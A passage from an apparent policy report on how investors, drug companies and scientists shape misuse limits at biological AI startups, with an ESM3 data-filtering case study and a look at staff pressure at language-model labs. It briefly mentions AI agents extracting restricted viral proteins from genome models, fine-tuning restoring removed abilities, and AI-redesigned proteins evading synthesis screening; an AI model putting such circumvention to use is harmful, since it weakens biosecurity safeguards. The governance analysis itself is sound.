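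The host then checks designs for similarity to known pathogens and for signs of hazardous functions. It also looks for behaviour over time that does not fit the scientist's stated purpose. A person reviews each warning, and the host can freeze the design in the meantime. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, the software flags designs by a scientist working on influenza vaccines because they resemble viral proteins, but a reviewer sees that they fit the declared project and lets the work continue. The same designs would prompt a more serious investigation if they came from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes.

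A drug company should find this much easier to accept than a model that lacks viral data or refuses to discuss it. The company already vets its scientists, and the startup already knows who the company is. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted the basic idea by restricting their life-science models to approved users. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, suggests that developers consider giving trusted users access for safe and defensive work before opening such tools more widely.

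The reviews could conflict with commercial secrecy, however, because a reviewer has to see a design to judge it, and drug companies work hard to hide their designs and targets. An arrangement in the Novartis contract could help. Novartis and Generate each had targets they did not want to reveal to the other, so they agreed to hire an independent gatekeeper. When Novartis wants to reserve a target it might use later, it names the target to the gatekeeper, who checks it against Generate's list and reports little more than whether it is available. A similar gatekeeper could keep a list of dangerous targets and alert the startup only when a customer asked for one. Like NTI's screen for protein-design tools, this would work better for targets than for finished designs.

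Another proposal, from Carter and colleagues, is for design tools to attach a signed record of the design process to each sequence. DNA suppliers could use the record to judge what the customer intended, but a drug company would then have to trust its supplier with more information about an unannounced drug.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not work for open-weight models, that a hostile state could set up a fake research institution, and that a genuine employee could misuse a model slowly enough to avoid notice. The last problem especially concerns drug companies, whose staff would be among the most trusted users. The entry standards could also favour large firms, because a host might look for a biosafety committee or a record of federally funded research, and a biotech with ten employees and no laboratory may have neither.

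Enforcement may be harder still. Feldman and colleagues want hosts to cut off institutions that repeatedly vouch for bad users, and to share lists of the institutions they remove so that these can't move to another host. A startup with thousands of small customers can afford to lose one. Generate's revenue in early 2026 came from its programmes with two drug companies, and a startup in that position would be very reluctant to suspend either company over a design it did not understand.

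Drug companies might still welcome identity checks, or even request them, if the alternative was a model with more filters. But checking a drug company's own scientists would not cover the startup's other users. To push the startup to limit misuse more generally, a drug company would have to refuse to sign until the startup checked those users too. The drug company would then probably face a higher price or a slower project.

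## What scientists trained in academic biology want, and what they can do inside a company

Scientists could restrain a biological AI startup more directly than investors or drug companies can. They choose the training data and run the model every day, whereas an outsider has to negotiate for the right to inspect either. Many of them trained in university laboratories under strict safety rules. But most biologists have learned how to prevent accidents and very little about deliberate misuse, so they may not apply the same caution to the misuse of AI models.

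### What biologists learn about safety

Safety training in a university laboratory mostly teaches people to avoid infecting themselves or letting anything escape. New members learn which of four biosafety levels applies to their work, and how to disinfect waste and report spills. Level 1 covers microbes that rarely harm healthy adults and requires only ordinary good practice. At level 4, which covers agents such as Ebola virus, researchers wear pressurised suits or work through sealed cabinets. For many experiments with genetically modified organisms, an institutional committee first checks whether the planned containment suits the organism.

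These habits are useful in a startup with its own laboratory, but less so in one that only trains models. Training a model can't infect anyone, so a containment committee has nothing to review. The main danger is that a stranger may misuse the model years later.

Friedman described this gap in the 2018 paper for NTI that proposed spending 1% of investment on biosecurity. Most academic training covered biosafety, he wrote, and the few courses that included biosecurity usually treated it as a matter of handling pathogens. He wanted scientists to ask what a malicious person could do with their work, whatever its purpose. In a Swiss study from the same year, *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, graduate students said their courses had not discussed misuse, even when they covered biosafety and scientific integrity. Researchers who worked with influenza viruses or prions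 were much more aware of the potential for misuse.

*Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) has the most detailed recent figures. In early 2022, the researchers invited 347 people in life-science departments at a prestigious American university to take a survey. Participants had to belong to a laboratory that directly manipulates DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. About half of those invited responded, and 127 participants remained after the researchers removed people who rushed or failed attention checks.

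To keep the survey short, most participants were randomly assigned questions about one of three risks: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of the laboratory's biological materials, or the release of information that others could misuse. Releasing a model's weights most resembles the last.

| | Laboratory accidents | Deliberate misuse | Release of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had formal training mainly about this risk | 70% | 13% | 7% |
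| Agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it | 71% | 82% | 93% |
| Non-faculty who considered it at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should | 4 of 19 | 1 of 24 | 4 of 22 |

Most participants therefore felt responsible for risks that few of them had been trained to handle. The last row covers postdocs, graduate students and staff, the people a startup is most likely to hire. Their most common answer was that they had never considered deliberate misuse or the release of dangerous information in connection with their own laboratory. They would probably be willing to think about misuse if a startup asked them to, but the startup could not count on them to raise the subject.

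Scientists also have little career incentive to raise these risks. Only seven participants thought career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of them, and most thought the pressures discouraged this.

The survey is limited as evidence about startups because only 33 to 37 people answered the questions on each risk, and all were bench scientists at one university rather than model builders. Greene and colleagues warn that companies have different rules and norms. They also suspect that the people who ignored the invitation care less about these risks than those who accepted it, in which case the survey would overstate scientists' concern.

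Training may have improved since 2022, but probably not by much. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says life-science education often overlooks biological risk. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a 2026 paper, still recommends that universities make education about dual-use research compulsory.

### What protein designers said in 2024

In November 2024, Curtis and colleagues ran a smaller survey of people who work more closely with the models, for their response to the US AI Safety Institute. The respondents belonged to Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 academic and private laboratories that grew out of protein-modelling software from David Baker's group. Some well-known AI design tools, including RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, also came from the consortium.

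The team shared the survey through a QR code on an auditorium screen at the consortium's European conference in Denmark, then posted it on a Slack workspace open to all members. About three quarters of the responses came during the conference, so most respondents were from Europe. The survey took around two minutes and was anonymous by default. Between 51 and 54 people answered each question about safety and security.

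Most survey respondents were at least moderately familiar with biosecurity and felt confident that they could evaluate the risks of their own work. Roughly half had come across at least one published article whose safety or security implications concerned them. Answers varied widely on whether safety or security concerns sometimes justify limiting access to protein design tools. Most respondents did not believe the justifications that developers had given for past limits.

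That last result does not mean that most respondents opposed limits, because a scientist can accept that some model might be too dangerous to release and still suspect that companies have used safety as an excuse for secrecy. Some protein designers already suspected this of Google DeepMind. Such distrust could make it harder for a startup to adopt a limit that is meant for safety, because its own scientists might assume that the motive was commercial.

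Respondents' confidence in their own judgement may also be misplaced. When asked an open question about how they had evaluated biosecurity, some described checks on individual proteins, such as predicting whether a design would be toxic or cause allergies, but nobody described testing a model. Curtis and colleagues point out that many respondents may have used models rather than built them, which would partly explain this.

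A survey this small proves little about the field. Even in a random sample of 54 people, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and this sample was not random. People read in the introduction that their answers might inform a comment to the US government, which may have attracted those worried about misuse or regulation. The published results also do not separate company scientists from academics. They are best read as evidence that protein designers disagree about limits, so a startup's scientists are unlikely to all demand the same one.

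### Open science and the careers built on it

Many of these scientists are more committed professionally to openness than to preventing misuse. Other researchers need a model's code and weights to check a paper's results. They also build on the model's internal workings, and Curtis and colleagues cite advances in protein design that would have been impossible if the original developers had offered their model only through a server. A small university group may lack the means to run managed access, so if a funder required it, the group might have to withhold its model from everyone.

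Protein designers also have technical objections to some limits. An amino acid sequence does not reveal the user's purpose, whereas the wording of a chatbot request sometimes does. A structure-prediction model that refuses to predict certain structures also fails at the job it was built for. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, a June 2026 summary of a *Nature* feature, mentions a concern about fairness. Researchers in poorly funded laboratories rely on open software to study and counter disease, so badly designed safeguards could hurt them most.

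Academic careers reward the same behaviour. In January 2026 NTI proposed a framework for managed access, with stricter checks on users for riskier tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a response from a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion and tenure committees, praises the proposal but questions whether university laboratories will adopt it. Such committees reward publications, open code and open weights. They took years to give credit for open-source software, and most would not yet give comparable credit for a managed-access release.

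Journals rarely discourage publication on biosecurity grounds. The American Society for Microbiology has a committee that gives extra review to papers with potential for misuse. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan said the committee had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity, according to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025).

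A job at a startup changes some of these rewards. Salary and the value of shares depend on the company's success, which may require keeping its model closed. But a scientist who might return to a university or apply to a rival company still benefits from papers and tools that other people use. Such scientists may well press managers for wider access, as the researchers who protested over AlphaFold 3 did. Their academic habits could therefore weaken limits meant to prevent misuse.

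In 2024, more than a hundred protein designers signed a statement generally favouring open access but accepting that developers may need to restrict AI systems that pose unresolved risks, according to The Decoder.

### Should control begin when someone orders DNA?

That statement of shared values and commitments came out of an October 2023 meeting at Baker's Institute for Protein Design in Seattle. Signatories promise to use AI for society's benefit and to avoid research that is likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. The institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* adds that they are obliged to report concerning research.

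The organisers presented the statement, with more than 100 signatures, at a conference in Boston in March 2024 (GeekWire, 2024). The number had reached 154 by 15 March (Rosetta Commons, *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools*, 2024) and was 186 in April 2025, so relatively few people joined after the first weeks. The promises are voluntary and personal, so they still morally bind a signatory who joins a startup but do not bind the startup itself.

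On security, the signatories focused mainly on DNA manufacture, because a design cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Baker and Church (2024) had made a similar case two months earlier in *Protein design meets biosecurity*. They supported screening and recording every synthesised sequence, and warned that overly restrictive AI rules could slow progress in protein design.

Some designers at a January 2025 workshop took the argument further, saying that a model's output is not itself a hazard and noting that scientists have to make and test many designs to find one that works. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting recommendations, which concentrate on three measures that don't limit models: synthesis screening that can handle AI designs, weighing the risks and benefits of design capabilities, and regular contact between scientists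 and policy specialists.

This position has considerable merit because a DNA supplier's checks apply whichever model produced the design, including models that careless developers have already released. The checks also leave honest researchers free to use any tool they like. But privately funded American laboratories can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. Curtis and colleagues, who also want governments to prioritize synthesis, expect existing screening tools to become less reliable as design improves.

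Rivera replied to the designers in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (September 2025) on behalf of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American nonprofit. Rivera accepts that a design has to be physically made before it can do harm, but expects models to produce more reliable designs soon, so an attacker would need to test fewer. Catching a threat at the design stage is also more effective than waiting for physical harm. DNA synthesis is one of the last points at which anyone can stop an attack, which is a good reason to have earlier defences too.

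Rivera does not conclude that developers should restrict today's tools. In Rivera's view, managed access would burden academic groups too much, and nobody has defined clearly enough which tools need it or who should qualify. Rivera would rather have government and outside experts agree on which capabilities are dangerous, then require extra review of any model that has them. This is more demanding than the designers' position, but a startup could accept it and change nothing until the government acted.

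Later experiments give some support to each side. The June 2026 summary from Rosetta Commons describes laboratory tests of proteins that AI had redesigned to get past screening software. Simple proteins often still worked, which weakens the case for relying on synthesis screening alone. Enzymes did not, which supports the designers' point that a convincing design may fail in the laboratory. Limits on the models are also unreliable, since researchers have used AI agents to get restricted viral proteins out of genome models and have restored missing abilities by fine-tuning models on public data.

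Scientists at a startup who share the designers' view that control belongs at DNA synthesis may not want their employer to set a misuse limit at all. They can care a great deal about biosecurity and never ask the company to exclude data or check users. The company can agree with them without doing much itself, because DNA suppliers would be responsible for most of the controls.

### Who signed the June 2026 letter

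In an open letter published on 3 June 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026), signatories ask Congress to require DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to screen orders, verify customers and keep records. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter. It had 69 signatories at first, according to NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology and national security. Later additions brought the total to 127.

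The counts below are based on the job titles printed with the names. Some counts are approximate because a few people have more than one role or lead companies that are hard to classify.

| Type of signatory | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers in biology, medicine or public health | about 40 |
| Founders of biotechnology or biosecurity companies, excluding DNA suppliers | about 20 |
| Staff of DNA suppliers | about 12 |
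| Leaders and staff of large AI developers, including OpenAI's foundation | 11 |
| Investors | 3 |
| Representatives of large drug companies | 0 |

Most of the others work in policy, national security or advocacy. The three investors are Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator, a firm that funds very young companies; Geoff Ralston, its former president; and Ankit Gupta, a current partner. Several of the company founders, including founders of Aclid, Valthos and Red Queen Bio, sell biological defences and would gain from tighter screening or greater public concern.

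Few signatories build biological AI models for a living. Eric Nguyen, the first author of the Evo paper, has done so, and he signed as head of the startup Radical Numerics. Nobody signed for Isomorphic, Generate, Chai, Profluent or Insilico, although Demis Hassabis, who founded Isomorphic, signed as head of Google DeepMind. The organisers may not have asked these companies, so their absence is not evidence of opposition.

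Baker also signed, which fits the position he took in 2024. The letter shows that prominent biologists will campaign for a legal requirement they agree with, but this one would apply to DNA suppliers and the makers of synthesis machines. The signatories do not ask model developers to limit anything, and they say that support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

### What a scientist can change from inside

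A company scientist who wants a misuse limit has the best chance of getting one if they ask before training begins. Participants in the survey by Greene and colleagues rated how burdensome it would be to deal with the risk of releasing dangerous information, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.4 for project design, 2.6 for data collection and 3.3 for writing and publication. They were thinking of laboratory research, but the same should be true of models, because viral sequences can be removed from a dataset with a filter and some checking, while a finished model may have to be retrained to remove what it learned from them.

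A scientist who prepares the data can often propose such a filter without going to the board. Keeping the filter in place is harder, because a colleague can later put the sequences back.

Curtis and colleagues reviewed how developers had assessed their models and found another weakness. All the risk evaluations they knew of seemed to have begun after the main training, and none had specified in advance what result would require a safeguard. A scientist who got a worrying result would have no agreed rule to cite and would have to persuade managers who had already paid for the model.

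Scientists also write the papers that accompany a release. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison included a careful risk analysis in their paper on Protein Set Transformer, a model trained on virus genomes. They calculated what share of the viruses in the training set infect humans and other mammals, counted sequences from official watchlists, and reported that independent experts had considered the model's effects before the code and weights were released. Company scientists could refuse to put their names on a paper without a similar analysis. This would give them some leverage at a company that wants scientific credit, but none at one that never publishes.

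The best-known warning from scientists at a drug-discovery company came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American firm that uses AI to look for medicines. Its scientists normally told their software to avoid toxic molecules. For a conference on threats from new technology, they had it look for toxic molecules instead, as a computer exercise. It soon proposed many that might be lethal, and the scientists made none of them. Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the warning in 2022 and suggested controls on access to such models and better ethical training for scientists. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) cited both the 2022 paper and that month's open letter in a letter to the White House science office about AI and synthetic DNA.

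The case shows that company scientists can raise the alarm about their own tools without a law requiring it, but it is much weaker evidence that staff put pressure on companies. The firm's founder co-wrote the paper, so nobody had to threaten management. The idea also came from outside the firm, through an invitation from a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons. The scientists admitted that they had not thought about misuse before, despite long experience using computers to find drugs. Their account fits the gap in training that Friedman described.

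### Hiring people whose job is to look for misuse

A startup can make up for its scientists' lack of training by hiring specialists. Lila Sciences, an American company that combines AI models with automated laboratories, is building a safety team. In January 2026 it advertised for someone with a doctorate in a biological or physical science, or related experience, who also knows the rules on dual-use research (*Research Scientist I/II, AI Safety, Biological/ Physical Sciences*). The scientist would test models for dangerous capabilities, lead exercises in which experts work out how someone could cause harm, and prepare data for safety systems. The team will also build systems to reduce the risks, according to another advertisement, *Staff / Principal Engineer, Technical Mitigations Research*. The company has already filled at least one safety post. David Peinador Veiga leads the design of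 its dangerous-capability evaluations, according to MATS, a research training programme.

Lila's laboratories make this team more important than it would be at a software company. The argument for control at synthesis depends on a design passing from the model's developer to a separate DNA supplier, which can inspect the order. A company with automated laboratories may itself design something, test it and feed the results back to the model. It may still buy its DNA from a supplier that screens orders, but it makes many of the later decisions in-house. According to Lila Sciences, its chief scientist is George Church, who co-wrote the 2024 article with Baker.

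A safety team could check whether the company keeps its limits, which outside stakeholders usually have no way to do. It also gives other scientists somewhere to take a concern. It is less clear how much power the team would have, since the job advertisements do not mention any authority to stop an experiment or delay a release. Lila Sciences' advertisement *Technical Program Manager, AI Safety* places the person who would run the team's operations inside the company's AI research group. That should help the safety staff learn about new models early, but it may also make them depend on managers who want those models finished.

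It is also unclear from the advertisements why Lila created the team. Its founders may have wanted one from the start, or an investor, a customer or the company's own scientists may have asked for it. If managers set up the team on their own initiative, it is a sign of voluntary restraint. The team becomes a source of stakeholder pressure only if its members are willing to refuse to work or withhold approval when managers overrule them.

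### Refusing and leaving

A scientist whose managers ignore a concern can refuse to do the work. An engineer's refusal to add human virus data to a model's training set may force managers to negotiate if nobody else understands the company's data, but it changes very little if a colleague can quickly do the job instead. Protein designers disagreed widely in the Rosetta survey about whether limits are justified, so it seems more likely that a colleague would do the work. A refusal by the whole team would be far more effective, but the team would first have to agree on what it wanted.

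Scientists can still threaten to leave, and in Hirschman's terms that threat is most persuasive when it backs up a complaint. But leaving can be expensive. Lila advertised its programme manager's job at $268,000 to $384,000 a year plus equity, and startup employees who leave early often forfeit some of their shares. A biologist with a rare skill may have other offers, but the new employer may not limit misuse any better.

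Neither Lila's recruitment nor the 2022 warning involved a scientist who refused to work or resigned in protest. A resignation over biosecurity could go unnoticed, because departing employees often sign confidentiality agreements and a scientist who describes a dangerous capability in public might help someone misuse it. At OpenAI, where staff have written public letters about safety, a protest can draw on hundreds of colleagues and constant press attention. In a startup with 30 employees, each scientist is harder to replace, but managers can guess who wrote an anonymous complaint.

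## One company tested against all three pressures: EvolutionaryScale and ESM3

EvolutionaryScale had prominent investors, drug companies as intended customers, and founders who came from open research. It also explained in detail the limits it set to prevent misuse, which few developers of biological models have done. In November 2025 its team moved to a nonprofit, so many of the same scientists have released models under two very different funders.

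### A startup that needed a lot of computing power

Alexander Rives led a team of about a dozen scientists at Meta who built the ESM family of protein models, including ESM-2. Meta disbanded the team in 2023 while cutting costs, and Rives founded EvolutionaryScale with a core group of former colleagues, according to Goldman (2024), in *Meta axed his AI biology research team*. The company launched publicly on 25 June 2024 with a new model, ESM3, and more than $142 million in seed funding. Investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross led the round with Lux Capital. Amazon and Nvidia's venture arm also took part, according to the launch announcement published by Amazon (2024). Rives said the round was that large because of the cost of computing.

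Amazon and Nvidia also helped sell the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, planned to offer every version of ESM3 to its customers, who included nine of the ten largest drug companies. Nvidia was helping make the models run faster. EvolutionaryScale therefore depended on Amazon for both money and access to customers.

The company was a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Its directors could probably have defended an expensive limit on misuse more easily than the directors of an ordinary company could.

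### What the company left out of the open model

ESM3 handles a protein's amino-acid sequence, shape and function together. A user can specify part of any of these, and the model proposes the rest. EvolutionaryScale trained it in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. It released only the weights of a special 1.4-billion-parameter version called ESM3-open.

Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* how they filtered the training data for this version. They listed about 4 million viral proteins, made a second list of proteins from organisms on the US government's list of select agents and toxins, and removed 10.6 million sequences that closely matched either list. The company trained its models on about 2.8 billion natural proteins, so the filter removed well under 1%. The team also deleted 14%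 of the keywords that users can enter to request a function, because they were associated with viruses or toxins.

To measure the effect, the team compared ESM3-open with a model of the same size, trained with the same amount of computing but without these exclusions.

| Test | Unfiltered model | ESM3-open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (28 datasets) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
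| Predicting the effects of mutations in other proteins (189 datasets) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Predicting the shapes of viral proteins | 0.66 | 0.63 |

(The first two rows give the correlation between predicted and measured effects, where 1 is perfect. The last row gives a score for accuracy, also out of 1.)

ESM3-open did about as well on viral mutations as a simple table of how readily one amino acid replaces another. It lost much less of its ability to predict the shapes of viral proteins. OpenFold's developers found something similar when they removed groups of protein shapes from the training data.

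Later research supports the claim that this kind of filter is selective. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on versions of ESM-2 trained from scratch. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the gap kept growing as training continued, while performance on other proteins barely changed. The study covers only one type of model and, like the ESM3 tests, measures skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. Epoch AI also points out that anyone who has a model's weights can undo data exclusion.

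Before the release, EvolutionaryScale gave outside scientists access to ESM3-open and a technical report on its risks. The scientists agreed unanimously that the benefits of release greatly outweighed the risks. The company organised this review itself, so it is weaker evidence than an independent assessment. The comparison in the table covers only 1.4-billion-parameter models, so it does not measure how well the 98-billion-parameter version handles viruses.

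### Why filter the free version and not the paid ones?

EvolutionaryScale trained the versions it offered commercially without the viral exclusion. It may have done so because it could check the users of its own servers. It could not control who used ESM3-open after release, so it had to make that model itself less dangerous. EvolutionaryScale's acceptable use policy, dated the day after the launch, required customers to disclose any use involving a "Sequence of Concern" and let the company restrict their access. Such checks matter if the model could be dangerous, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3 meets many of the European Union's criteria for a model with systemic risk.

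This explanation depends on how well the checks work, and a disclosure rule does little to stop an attacker who lies. EvolutionaryScale also broadened access over time. It began with a closed trial and gave priority to applicants with promising projects, but in January 2025 it opened a public trial to scientists in universities and industry, according to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*. AWS planned to reach hundreds of thousands of researchers, far too many for EvolutionaryScale to know personally.

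The commercial explanation is that some customers would pay for a model that works well on viruses. In the same launch post, EvolutionaryScale praised BioNTech and InstaDeep for using an earlier ESM model to monitor COVID-19. The two companies flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. A vaccine company hoping to do the same would have little use for a model that handles viral mutations poorly.

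Other differences between the versions also look commercial. Hayes and colleagues trained ESM3-open without a large collection of antibody sequences. Leaving those out has no obvious security benefit, but antibodies matter to drug companies because they account for roughly a quarter of new US drug approvals (Biohub, 2026). EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* limits the open version to non-commercial purposes, though the company's homepage lists a more permissive licence, so it may have relaxed the restriction later. As with AlphaFold 3, customers of the hosted service could not use its output to train similar models.

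Commercial motives explain the small size of the open model, the missing antibodies and the licence fairly well. They explain the viral filter less well, because those other restrictions already protected the company's sales. EvolutionaryScale also had no commercial need to delete keywords about toxins or ask outsiders to review the risks. Safety was probably the main reason it filtered the open model.

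It is harder to explain on safety grounds why the company did not also offer most paying customers a filtered version. The filter barely affected performance on non-viral proteins, so a company designing industrial enzymes would hardly have noticed it. EvolutionaryScale could then have reserved the unfiltered version for approved virologists. But offering both versions would have meant training the 98-billion-parameter model twice, at great expense. If the company could afford only one such model, it had to choose between losing some customers and leaving the viral data in.

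### Who might have demanded the filter?

Investors clearly controlled something EvolutionaryScale needed, but there is no public evidence that they met the other conditions for stakeholder pressure, which are wanting the filter, having a financial stake in it and being able to check it. Friedman told Goldman that he invested because the team had invented protein language models and Rives had the ambition and expertise to succeed. His published remarks do not mention safety. Lux has discussed the danger of engineered bioweapons on its podcast, so one of its partners may have raised misuse during due diligence, but this is a guess. Amazon was best placed to check the filter because it would host the models, but it planned to distribute the unfiltered versions.

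The dates don't show whether investors asked for the filter, because the company announced the funding and the filtered model on the same day. If an investor did ask for it, the limit required little sacrifice and didn't affect the commercial product. The founders' own preferences explain the filter at least as well as investor pressure does, and there is much more evidence for those preferences.

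Commercial customers had less opportunity to influence the open model because EvolutionaryScale was only just introducing its product. The launch announcement does not name any drug company that had signed up for ESM3. The only documented condition was one EvolutionaryScale placed on customers, who had to disclose certain uses to the company. If customers had any effect, they probably discouraged the company from filtering the paid versions, since vaccine developers, judging by their products, are interested in viral data.

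The founding scientists wanted some limits. They promised to evaluate their models before deployment, take precautions, and tell the public and governments about the risks. They said they were inspired by the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on principles for genetic engineering. The team had also signed the 2024 community commitments on protein design, which Hayes and colleagues cite as guidance for the open release.

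However, Rives and his co-founders ran the company, so they could decide to filter the data without threatening to resign or refusing to work. Their restraint was voluntary, and the norms of their profession probably strengthened it. Junior scientists may have pressed the founders to go further, but there is no public record of it.

Reputation may have mattered too. A new company that wants scientists to use its model has good reason to look careful, and the launch post included a section on responsible development. Regulation is a less convincing explanation, because fear of the 2023 executive order would be a better reason to filter the largest ESM3 model than the smallest. The largest used about 10²⁴ computing operations, ten times the order's reporting threshold.

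### How the limits changed at Biohub

On 6 November 2025 Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg reorganised their philanthropy, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, around a biomedical research institute called Biohub. The initiative bought EvolutionaryScale for an undisclosed price, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025). Biohub said the EvolutionaryScale team was joining the institute, and the startup's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, called the deal a "strategic transaction" in *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction*. Rives became head of science, and the team was working for Zuckerberg again, two years after Meta disbanded it.

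Biohub is a nonprofit with no shareholders, so the venture investors presumably lost any formal say they had over the team's future models. Many of the scientists stayed involved. Of the 25 people who co-wrote the published ESM3 paper, 15 also co-wrote the preprint for Biohub's next major release, including all six who shared first authorship in 2024.

That release, on 27 May 2026, included ESMC, a protein language model, and ESMFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and can help design new ones that bind to a chosen target. Between 36% and 88% of the small binding proteins Biohub designed for five disease targets worked in laboratory tests, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026).

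The right-hand column below draws mainly on Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* and Biohub's *ESMC 6B*.

| | ESM3, June 2024 | ESMC and ESMFold2, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models with open weights | A special version of the smallest size | ESMFold2 and all sizes of ESMC, up to 6 billion parameters |
| Commercial use of the open weights | Not allowed at launch | Allowed |
| Viral training data | Removed from the open version only | No removal mentioned |
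| Checks before release | Tests on viral proteins and a review by outside scientists | Risk assessments of each part of the release, and tests of skills relevant to misuse |
| Limits on the hosted service | Customers had to disclose sequences of concern | Filters restrict keywords and sequences linked to controlled pathogens and toxins |

Biohub describes the databases it used to train ESMC but does not mention excluding viral sequences. Since EvolutionaryScale had advertised its filter, the omission suggests, but does not prove, that Biohub kept them.

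The hosted service has clearer rules than before. Researchers who need restricted keywords or sequences can apply for an exemption, and a decision may take up to 30 days, according to Biohub's *Request for Research Access*. But the filters cover only Biohub's platform. People can download the same models and run them on their own computers, so the filters do little to stop a capable attacker.

Biohub has also strengthened its review process by setting up a safety team, which assesses models before release and compares each one with similar tools that are already public. Jassi Pannu, whose work on dangerous capabilities appears earlier in this report, is an author of the 2026 preprint. Pannu has proposed restricting access to an estimated 1% of biological data, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*. A team with that expertise probably left viral data in deliberately, because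 it judged that the models added little to the risk from existing tools or that the benefits justified the risk.

### What the change of funder can show

The end of the ban on commercial use is the easiest change to interpret. In December 2024 EvolutionaryScale released a 600-million-parameter ESMC model under a non-commercial licence, according to *esmc-600m-2024-12*. Biohub now offers its ESMC models under a licence that allows commercial use. This supports the commercial explanation for the earlier licence, because a startup that sells access has a reason to stop companies from using its models for free and a philanthropy does not.

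The apparent loss of the viral filter is more puzzling. Investors may have insisted on the filter and the scientists dropped it once the investors were gone, but investors who cared that much about viral data would probably also have objected to the unfiltered commercial versions. The scientists may instead have changed their minds after two more years of research, or decided that good evaluations made a filter unnecessary.

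The founders' commitment to safety may explain the limits on ESM3, but it did not bind them to any particular limit. They kept evaluating their models before release, but they seem to have stopped excluding training data. They had always valued openness too, and their new employer, Biohub, encouraged it. Biohub's press release explains the benefits of open science at length and does not mention misuse. According to Scientific American, other scientists were especially impressed that ESMFold2 was fully open source. A team that wants its peers' approval may therefore feel more pressure to share a model than to restrict it.

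Too much else changed for this case to isolate the effect of investors. Biohub replaced the investors with a wealthy philanthropic funder that has its own goals, and the team no longer had to make a profit from drug companies. The executive order was no longer in force, competing open models had improved, and ESMC and ESMFold2 do different jobs from ESM3. Amazon, one of the investors, may also still have some influence, because AWS was due to distribute the new models, according to BioPharm International's *Biohub Open-Source AI Model Targets Protein Design for Drug Discovery* (2026).

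The most useful further evidence would be an account from Rives or another founder about who first proposed the viral filter and whether anyone objected when the team planned the 2026 release.

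## Employee and board pressure at language-model labs, compared with biological startups

The founders of EvolutionaryScale could filter ESM3's training data without a superior's permission. At the frontier language-model labs, most employees who want limits on misuse have to persuade someone above them, and some have argued with their managers in public. OpenAI and Anthropic also have directors or trustees whose duties include protecting a public mission. Pressure from staff and boards could explain why 95% of the frontier language models in Epoch AI's census have a documented safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the other models.

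### What gives a lab's employees power

Few people know how to train a frontier language model, and several very rich companies compete to hire them. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, where courts refuse to enforce most noncompete agreements. A researcher who resigns may therefore take a rare skill to a rival within weeks.

Owning shares can make employees more or less willing to challenge their company. Those who have already sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to resign over a principle, but those still waiting to sell have good reason to avoid anything that delays a product, as misuse limits sometimes do.

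Reporters follow language-model labs closely, so an internal dispute can become international news within a day. The labs also employ safety researchers to look for dangers. These researchers see the test results, so managers can't easily dismiss their objections as uninformed. Their threat to leave may be weaker than other employees', though, because a company can often launch its next product without them. The engineers who keep the models running could stop a launch much sooner by leaving.

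### Resignations, letters and dismissals

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned, as did Jan Leike, who had led a team with him that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike complained publicly that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety, and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the team. The departures combined what Hirschman called exit (leaving) and voice (complaining), but they also left the company with fewer people likely to complain the next time.

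Reporters then revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Within days of the story, OpenAI dropped the condition and released former employees from it. This is one of the clearest successes for staff at a language-model lab, but it did not change what the models could do.

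On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism, to tolerate it from current staff, to set up an anonymous way to report risks to directors and regulators, and not to punish people who go public after other routes fail. They did not threaten to resign or ask for a limit on any model. These protections would still help an employee who wanted a limit, particularly if managers were concealing a worrying test result.

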